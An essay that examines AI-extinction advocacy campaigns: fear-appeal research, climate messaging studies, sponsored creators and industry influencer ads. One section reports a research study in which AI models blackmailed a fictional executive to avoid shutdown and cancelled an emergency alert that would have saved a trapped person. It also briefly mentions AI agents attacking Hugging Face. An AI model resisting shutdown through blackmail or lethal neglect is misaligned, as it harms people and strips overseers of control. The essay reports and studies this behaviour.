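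ControlAI asks people to write to a lawmaker, which takes more effort, but it is clearer how doing so could have an effect. ControlAI also says that such messages helped to win over British lawmakers. The theory recommends statements like this, which tell people that the requested action works ("response efficacy"). However, emails alone won so few signatures in Britain that ControlAI can't promise much without exaggerating.

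Both campaigns benefit from asking for a one-time action. In Tannenbaum and colleagues' data, fear appeals for one-time actions had an average effect of 0.43, compared with 0.21 for repeated actions. ControlAI also hopes that supporters will give five minutes every week, which is harder to encourage with fear.

### What gloom did for the climate

Climate campaigners have argued for years about whether frightening people makes them act or give up. Vlasceanu, Doell and colleagues (2024), in *Addressing climate change with behavioral science*, tested 11 approaches on 59,440 people in 63 countries, including a "doom and gloom" message about the consequences of climate change. A control group read a passage of literature. The researchers then measured belief in climate change, support for climate policies, willingness to share a fact about the climate on social media, and effort on a dull task.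 In the task, people could search up to eight pages of numbers for certain combinations, and the researchers paid for one real tree for each page completed.

Of the 11 messages, the gloomy one increased people's willingness to share the most, by 12.1%. But it reduced the number of trees people earned, and it lowered support for climate policies among people who had started with low to moderate belief in climate change. Tannenbaum and colleagues didn't find this kind of backfire in their averages.

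The approaches that reduced tree planting also took the longest, so some of the reduction may have occurred because participants were only willing to spend so much time on a survey. When Vlasceanu and colleagues adjusted for time, five other approaches increased planting, but some of the negative effects remained. They suggest that people who have just heard how enormous the problem is may feel that planting a few trees is futile. That would fit Witte's theory, but the experiment can't confirm it.

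The rise in sharing probably carries over to ads about AI, though its size may differ, and it would be valuable to advertisers because shared videos bring free views. The loss of effort is less certain to carry over. Searching through numbers is tedious and is little like sending a letter through an online tool, and people who press a button straight after an ad have no time to get tired.

AI campaigners should worry most about the finding that gloom reduced policy support among climate doubters. Most participants in this study were not in that group, as average belief in climate change was 85.7%. But an advertiser who buys showings to the general public will reach many people who find human extinction from AI far-fetched. If they react like the climate doubters, a frightening ad could draw more attention to the subject while reducing support for a ban among the people it most needs to persuade.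 This may not happen, because doubts about climate change have had decades to become part of political identity in some countries, and doubts about AI risk are newer. If it did, a campaign that counted only shares and clicks would miss the loss of support.

A more recent climate study measured actions closer to what ControlAI asks of people. *A megastudy of behavioral interventions* (Goldwert, Constantino and colleagues, 2026) tested 17 approaches on 31,324 Americans and measured several forms of advocacy, including whether people would write a letter to their representative, which the researchers then delivered. The most consistently effective approach described successful climate campaigns and told people that taking part would make them happier. It raised advocacy by up to 10 percentage points. An appeal to keep America's natural monuments pure and sacred also did well, and it worked even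 among Republicans.

The winning message relied on efficacy and pleasure, with little or no fear. AI campaigners may still need to explain the threat, because Americans already know about climate change, while many have never heard that AI could kill everyone. But the result suggests that once people know, the next ad should focus more on what other supporters have achieved.

### Extinction among other worries about AI

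Early tests of messages about AI extinction were modest. In 2023, Samoylov's Campaign for AI Safety used surveys to compare billboard slogans, and the Existential Risk Observatory also surveyed the public in that period. Surveys can help a small group avoid slogans that people misunderstand, but reading a slogan in a survey is very different from driving past it. The surveys also predate most of the events that campaigns now cite, such as the attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents. People who have since seen AI do alarming things may find the same slogans more believable.

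Critics of extinction campaigns often argue that they backfire in a different way, because talk of human extinction distracts the public from harm that AI is already doing. Hoes and Gilardi (2025) tested this in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* and found that it does not. In a summary of the 10,800-participant study, quoted in the LessWrong post *Worries About AI Are Usually Complements Not Substitutes*, Hoes says that people consistently put bias, misinformation and job loss ahead of "sci-fi doom". In an announcement from the University of Zurich, Hoes claims only that attention to long-term risks does not come "automatically" at the expense of present ones.

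This is good evidence against one kind of backfire, though it comes from a survey rather than months of heavy advertising. It also shows that extinction ads have to compete with more immediate concerns, since people who hear apocalyptic warnings still care more about the present. The Seismic Foundation has found that the public ranks existential risk lowest among its worries about AI.

A low ranking could mean that people have considered extinction and dismissed it, or that they have hardly thought about it. An ad can do much more in the second case. The Future of Life Institute's choice to advertise about jobs, friendship and children makes sense if it wants to start from what people already care about. ControlAI has a harder task because it wants extinction risk to become a top-ten political issue. People would have to agree that the danger is real, rank it above their worries about work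 and home, and keep it there after the ad is over.

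## What tone should the ads take, and does paying for the message cost trust?

ControlAI's leaders want their ads to be only about extinction, and they cite environmentalism as a warning. Miotti and colleagues argue that environmental groups welcomed anyone who liked the idea of the environment, whatever their reasons. They say the movement became famous but also became linked to anti-capitalist groups, and often opposed things that would have helped the climate, such as nuclear power and carbon capture. They expect a movement built on general dislike of AI to go wrong in the same way and settle for half-measures.

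They also think plain speech works. In their experience, most people find it intuitive that it's dangerous to build something very powerful that nobody understands, and one honest conversation is often enough to win someone over. Jeffrey Ladish, a former Anthropic security engineer who launched the nonprofit Palisade Research, came to a similar view by talking to strangers in bars, airports and Ubers. According to The Philadelphia Inquirer, he tells them "I think we might all die", and they want to hear more.

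But Ladish and ControlAI have spoken plainly in conversations, where a stranger in a bar or a lawmaker in a briefing can ask how AI would cause human extinction. Viewers of a 15-second ad can't ask questions, so this experience is better evidence for speaking plainly in briefings than in ads.

The Future of Life Institute (FLI) appeals to family, work and human control. Its best argument is that people who disagree about extinction can still agree that humans should stay in charge. FLI supports *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026), as do the actors' union SAG-AFTRA, the American Federation of Teachers, the Institute for Family Studies, the Congress of Christian Leaders and Progressive Democrats of America. Ben Cumming, FLI's head of communications, told The Philadelphia Inquirer that no other issue had Steve Bannon, Ralph Nader, Glenn Beck and Bernie Sanders on the same side. A campaign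 that began with "AI will kill everyone" would probably have lost some of these allies.

The Future of Life Institute reports that 83% of Americans polled agreed that "Humanity must remain in control of AI", and 77% agreed that companies must not exploit children through emotional attachment to AI. These statements are easy to agree with, so the poll would be more useful with a question about what people would give up to keep control.

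FLI's chief executive, Anthony Aguirre, was more specific when he told Cardinal & Pine that he wants outside testing of AI systems before companies release them, much as governments require for drugs. He called this the "bare minimum". ControlAI's fear of half-measures applies to this proposal, since a government could require such tests and still let companies work towards superintelligence. But a state legislature can pass a testing law, whereas it has no power to impose an international ban.

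The two groups are closer than they appear from their ads. ControlAI also signed the declaration, so it is willing to join a broad coalition even though it keeps its own message narrow.

### Does "Do not accept" leave out the argument?

In 2024, MIRI said it would accept being "discounted or uninvited" for a while to keep its reputation as "straight shooters". The film it released with Don't Panic in November 2026 communicates differently, leading with emotion and leaving the argument to the campaign's website.

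rcc welcomed MIRI's investment in a campaign but doubted that the film would convince anyone new to the subject. The film claims that superintelligence threatens everything we love without explaining why. It makes people feel that extinction would be terrible, which they already believed, and then asks them to oppose superintelligence. Nothing connects the two. To show how this might look to an outsider, rcc imagined an ad claiming that scientists are trying to kill you and directing you to a website called donotsupport.science.

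rcc also complained that neither the film nor the website defines superintelligence. Viewers may confuse it with "Super Intelligence", President Trump's new name for AI in general. This could be a serious problem for ControlAI as well. If people think superintelligence means today's chatbots, a demand to prohibit it sounds like a demand to take away ChatGPT.

Caleb Biddulph replied that many people already distrust AI companies and know the idea of murderous AI from films like *The Terminator*. Biddulph wrote that AI safety has plenty of material for people who enjoy intellectual arguments, but that many others respond better if the emotion comes first. Seth Herd thought any advertising was better than none. In Herd's view, societies use ads to communicate about issues they care about, so a lack of ads suggests that very few people really care.

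rcc agreed that an emotional appeal was a good direction, but insisted that the emotion has to attach to the thing the ad wants to stop. The public's idea of AI comes from bad helpdesk chatbots and jokes about hallucinations, and it's a long way from those to the Terminator.

rcc has the better of this exchange. Biddulph defends emotional appeals in general, which rcc doesn't dispute, and relies on viewers to supply the missing link from science fiction. Many of them would then imagine robots that hate people, whereas the usual argument is that AI could kill us without any malice. MIRI could fix much of this with one sentence in the film about why companies can't control what they are building.

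Herd's claim is also too strong. In the climate experiment, gloomy messages lowered policy support among doubters, which suggests that some ads could be worse than none. But Herd may be right about how people interpret silence. People expect anyone who believes in a deadly danger to act like it, and Miotti and colleagues say lawmakers find it "weak and almost fake" when an expert signs one statement and then stays quiet.

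The journalist Taylor Lorenz had a different complaint about Jacob Coxon's resignation post. She accused him of "vagueposting and fomenting fear" because he gave no specific instances of negligence that anyone could correct, and she expected this to lead to "terrible policy" (Fortune, 2026). ControlAI also thinks vagueness produces bad policy, but it wants people to be specific about the danger, while Lorenz wants evidence of what companies did wrong. MIRI's website offers some of both by listing incidents and broken promises, but only viewers who visit the site will see the list.

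### From "blackmail" to "murder"

Drew Spartz, who runs the YouTube channel Species, made a video about an Anthropic experiment in which a chatbot used blackmail to avoid a shutdown. The video flopped at first. He told an audience of content creators that a detail he found deep in Anthropic's paper led him to replace "blackmail" in the title with "murder", and that the video reached 10 million views after the change.

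Anthropic published the research, *Agentic Misalignment*, in June 2025. It gave 16 AI models, one at a time, access to the email of a fictional company. In the blackmail test, the model learned that an executive was going to shut it down at 5 p.m. and that he was having an affair. Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash blackmailed him in 96% of runs, while GPT-4.1 and Grok 3 Beta did so in 80%.

*谁在给我们制造 AI 焦虑* (2026), an article on the Chinese business site Huxiu (虎嗅网), describes the conditions of an AI blackmail experiment that headlines and short videos tend to leave out. The researchers had deliberately left the models almost no legitimate way out. When they removed both the threat of shutdown and the conflict with the company's goals, no model blackmailed anyone. Anthropic had never seen this behaviour in real use.

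The word "murder" has some basis too. In a more extreme test, the fictional executive was trapped in a server room in lethal conditions, and the model could cancel the emergency alert. Most models canceled it at least some of the time. Anthropic considered this scenario less realistic than the blackmail one.

So Spartz didn't invent the word "murder", but a viewer could easily take the title to mean that an AI had killed a real person. The extra views can't all be credited to the title, since YouTube's recommendations sometimes revive a video for other reasons. But an advertiser who tests new versions every two weeks and keeps whichever gets the most clicks will tend to end up with similarly misleading wording. To avoid that, somebody has to reject misleading versions before the test, when nobody yet knows how many clicks they would get.

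### Paying the messenger

ControlAI sponsored an episode about AI on SciShow, the channel of Hank Green, whom many viewers trust to explain science. But Green wrote in a statement to The Philadelphia Inquirer that he leaned toward thinking "it's silly to think AI would kill us", while adding that he was a very optimistic person. He said he wanted his viewers to hear a range of views, and pointed to unsponsored interviews with critics of AI hype, with Bernie Sanders, and with a co-author of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*.

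A presenter can fairly explain a view he doesn't hold, as teachers do. But viewers of a sponsored episode may assume that Green shares the sponsor's fear, and would probably want to know that he doesn't. A blogger at fromjason.xyz was suspicious of Green's AI videos in general, and complained that viewers would never learn that many people see talk of an AI apocalypse as a way for large companies to get rules that shut out open-source competitors.

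In September 2026, the physicist and YouTuber Sabine Hossenfelder published a video about being offered money to warn that AI would kill us. She turned the offer down. Accounts differ on who made it. According to 虎嗅网, a lobbying group that wouldn't reveal its funder sent her a finished script, which specified the papers to cite and the fear to show on camera. 4gravitons (2026), in *Everybody Who Isn’t ”Viewers Like You”*, says the offer came from effective altruists, philanthropists who try to do the most good with their money and fund educational videos about AI. Neither account names the group or gives the amount.

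4gravitons, a blog by a physicist, defends this kind of funding for some channels. Foundations and companies have long paid for children's programmes on American public television because they want children to learn something. People accept this because the programmes teach known facts. Hossenfelder's viewers come for her own judgment of disputed ideas, so taking the money would have been wrong for her, though normal for an educator.

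The distinction is useful, but it doesn't suit extinction risk well. 4gravitons trusts sponsored educators partly because their topics aren't new, but experts still disagree sharply about whether AI could kill everyone. An educational channel paid to explain the subject has to make the same judgments about evidence that 4gravitons wants to keep free of sponsors.

FLI's campaign, Protect What's Human, also recruits creators. 虎嗅网 reports that the public relations firm People First runs the recruitment and looks for builders, teachers, parents, musicians and veterans. Creators write to a common framework, revise and publish, and they are paid within 10 to 15 working days, however few followers they have. This may be a good way to find speakers whom ordinary voters trust, but posts that look like a neighbour's own opinion have gone through an agency.

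The groups have said little about who has final approval of a script. ControlAI gave Rational Animations several rounds of feedback on their video, and the narrator told viewers about ControlAI's support. Miotti and colleagues commit to "honesty, openness, and democracy", but when they describe working with creators, they don't explain what a sponsor may change or what a creator must disclose. A short public policy on both would take little effort to write and would address many of these suspicions.

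### The industry's influencers

The AI industry's allies also pay for messages. One of them is Build American AI, the nonprofit arm of Leading the Future, a super PAC (a political committee that can raise and spend unlimited sums on elections) with money from AI executives and investors. Taylor Lorenz, who reports on paid messaging, revealed Build American AI's campaign in WIRED after an agency working for it tried to recruit her.

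The Tech Oversight Project, which opposes the super PAC, quotes her report at length in its press release *OpenAI, Palantir, Andreessen Horowitz-Funded Dark Money Network Pushed Deceptive, Unethical Influencer Ad* (2026). Agencies offered deals such as $5,000 per TikTok video to present China's progress in AI as a threat. In a sample script, the creator worries that China would get "personal data from me and my kids" and ends with "I'm Team USA!!!"

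The press release's description of these ads as undisclosed is only partly right. Two influencers whom Lorenz named had labelled their posts as ads but hadn't said who paid for them. For a political message, the sponsor's identity matters more than the label, because a viewer who knows only that someone paid for a video can't judge why the sponsor wanted it made.

By this standard, the Rational Animations video did much better than Build American AI's posts. The offer to Hossenfelder, if 虎嗅网 describes it correctly, was no better than the posts. How much trust either side has lost is unknown. The sponsor made little difference in the tests of presidential ads, but those viewers saw ordinary campaign ads, not a favourite creator who turned out to be reading a client's script.

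### Do warnings of doom sell AI?

Some critics think extinction warnings help the companies they are supposed to restrain. In *AI might "kill us all." That's still a savvy sales pitch*, Serazio (2026), a professor of communication, argues that a company heading for a trillion-dollar stock market listing needs investors to believe its product is extraordinarily powerful, and that nothing sounds more powerful than a technology that could end civilization. Such a technology would also seem able to handle routine tasks like email. Serazio accepts that the risk may be real, but thinks the warnings work as a sales pitch whether or not anyone intends it.

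Anthropic came close to proving his point in July 2026, when it ran a commercial during a World Cup quarterfinal that raised fears about AI and then presented the company as the answer. *New Anthropic Ad Implies AI Could Kill Us All* (Landymore, 2026) describes a burning house, an algorithm scanning faces in a crowd, and a voice asking "Who's going to hit the brakes if we need to?" before a shot of a cemetery. The tagline was "There's hope in hard questions". Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, wrote that he had thought the ad was satire.

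Axios reported that Anthropic's Evan Hubinger says he and his colleagues "really do earnestly believe" AI could kill everyone. They may well be sincere, but Serazio's argument doesn't require anyone to be lying. A better reply to Serazio is that the companies can't profit from what ControlAI and MIRI ask for, because if their ads succeed, it will be illegal to build the product that investors are paying for.

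The companies also talk about doom less consistently than this objection implies. Miotti and colleagues cite Anthropic's head of growth, who said the company keeps making its communications "softer". They also describe a Senate exchange in which a senator asked Altman whether he had jobs in mind when he called superhuman AI probably the greatest threat to humanity's existence. Altman didn't correct him and went on to talk about jobs.

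Some donors to AI safety work also have interests in AI companies. Dustin Moskovitz and Jaan Tallinn, two of the most influential, were early investors in Anthropic. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI employee and a critic of its safety practices, denies that advocates raise the alarm to help AI companies, but sees "a real risk" of many advocates being too close to them.

Kayser-Bril (2026), in *How “existential risk” became the AI industry’s most successful strategy*, makes a more political version of the objection for AlgorithmWatch, a group that monitors automated decision-making. Tobacco companies delayed regulation by asking for more research into the harm they were doing, and Kayser-Bril argues that AI companies delay it by directing attention to harm that hasn't happened. In September 2023, Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, repeated the extinction warning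 and moments later praised the voluntary rules that American AI companies had designed. A few months after that, she pushed to weaken much of the EU's AI Act.

This order of events is suggestive, but companies had ordinary commercial reasons to lobby against the Act, and Kayser-Bril doesn't show that talk of extinction changed the outcome. Hoes and Gilardi found that such talk doesn't distract people from present harms, but this only partly answers the objection because they studied the public, not the Commission. The objection applies much more to a chief executive who warns of extinction and offers voluntary rules than to a group that buys ads calling for a ban.

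### Is public distrust manufactured?

David Sacks, then President Trump's adviser on AI and cryptocurrency, claimed in November 2025 that a "Doomer Industrial Complex" had manufactured Americans' distrust of AI. He added that 83% of people polled in China think AI's benefits outweigh its harms, compared with 39% in the United States. Roytburg (2025), in *You don't hate AI because of genuine dislike*, traces the "Doomer Industrial Complex" claim to Nirit Weiss-Blatt, a researcher who has mapped hundreds of groups concerned with extinction risk. Weiss-Blatt counts more than $1 billion from a few donors and calls the result a top-down movement.

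Donors did spend the money, but it paid for technical research and other efforts to study or reduce the risk as well as publicity. The gap between China and the United States could have many other causes, such as different media and different experiences of new technology. Matthew Adelstein, a student who writes about effective altruism, gave Roytburg the best reply, which is that people mostly worry about cheating, bias and lost jobs, and these donors don't talk about those. If spending $1 billion had caused the public's fears, extinction would presumably not rank last among them.

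Others have made similar accusations on thin evidence. Elon Musk called Coxon's post a "psyop" (psychological operation). According to 虎嗅网, Coxon had polished the text with friends and arranged help with the first reposts. That is normal publicity and doesn't show that anyone paid for the post. WNYC's *The theory taking the rich by storm* reports that wealthy investors suspect China of paying Americans to oppose data centres, despite a lack of evidence. Advocates who hide their sponsors make such accusations easier to believe.

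### Money on both sides

Merve Hickok, the president of the Center for AI & Digital Policy, told The Philadelphia Inquirer that the large sums going to the opposing camps have polarised the field. Policymakers now either embrace AI safety or, like the Trump administration, push back against it, while the effects of AI on civil rights need more attention. FLI can point to its broad coalition, which includes unions and churches. Hickok's own centre signed the declaration, so she evidently doesn't object to working with these groups. But the coalition doesn't stop a super PAC from making AI safety a partisan issue in an election.

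This is a problem for ControlAI's budget. Miotti and colleagues think $50 million a year could be enough, partly because "approximately no one wants to die from ASI", so they expect little organised opposition. Leading the Future says it has more than $140 million in donations and pledges, nearly three times that amount. Its donors can oppose the campaign without defending extinction, by persuading people that the danger is imaginary or that China will win the race. Build American AI already makes the second argument in its scripts.

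### The attack on Sam Altman's home

After someone threw a Molotov cocktail at Altman's home in 2026, Chris Lehane, OpenAI's chief global affairs officer, was among the industry figures who blamed the rhetoric of "doomers". The Philadelphia Inquirer reported that someone using the alleged attacker's name had written about *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* on Substack. MIRI advertised that book on billboards, but the post doesn't show that the book, let alone an ad for it, led to the attack. No published evidence connects the attack to any paid campaign.

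The worry has some basis, though. Someone who believes that a few named people are about to kill everyone could conclude that violence is justified, and a campaign with billions of impressions will reach some unstable people. Advertisers can reduce this risk by focusing on laws instead of individuals and giving frightened viewers something peaceful to do. ControlAI does both by asking viewers to write to a lawmaker.

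Some of the most violent language may have come from the other side. Lorenz and Tyler Johnston of the Midas Project, an industry watchdog, linked Build American AI to an X account called "John Doomer", which posed as an opponent of AI. Two weeks before the attack, according to the newsletter Obsolete, the account answered a warning about AI with a picture of an assault rifle and the words "we don't call 911". There is no evidence that the attacker saw that post either.
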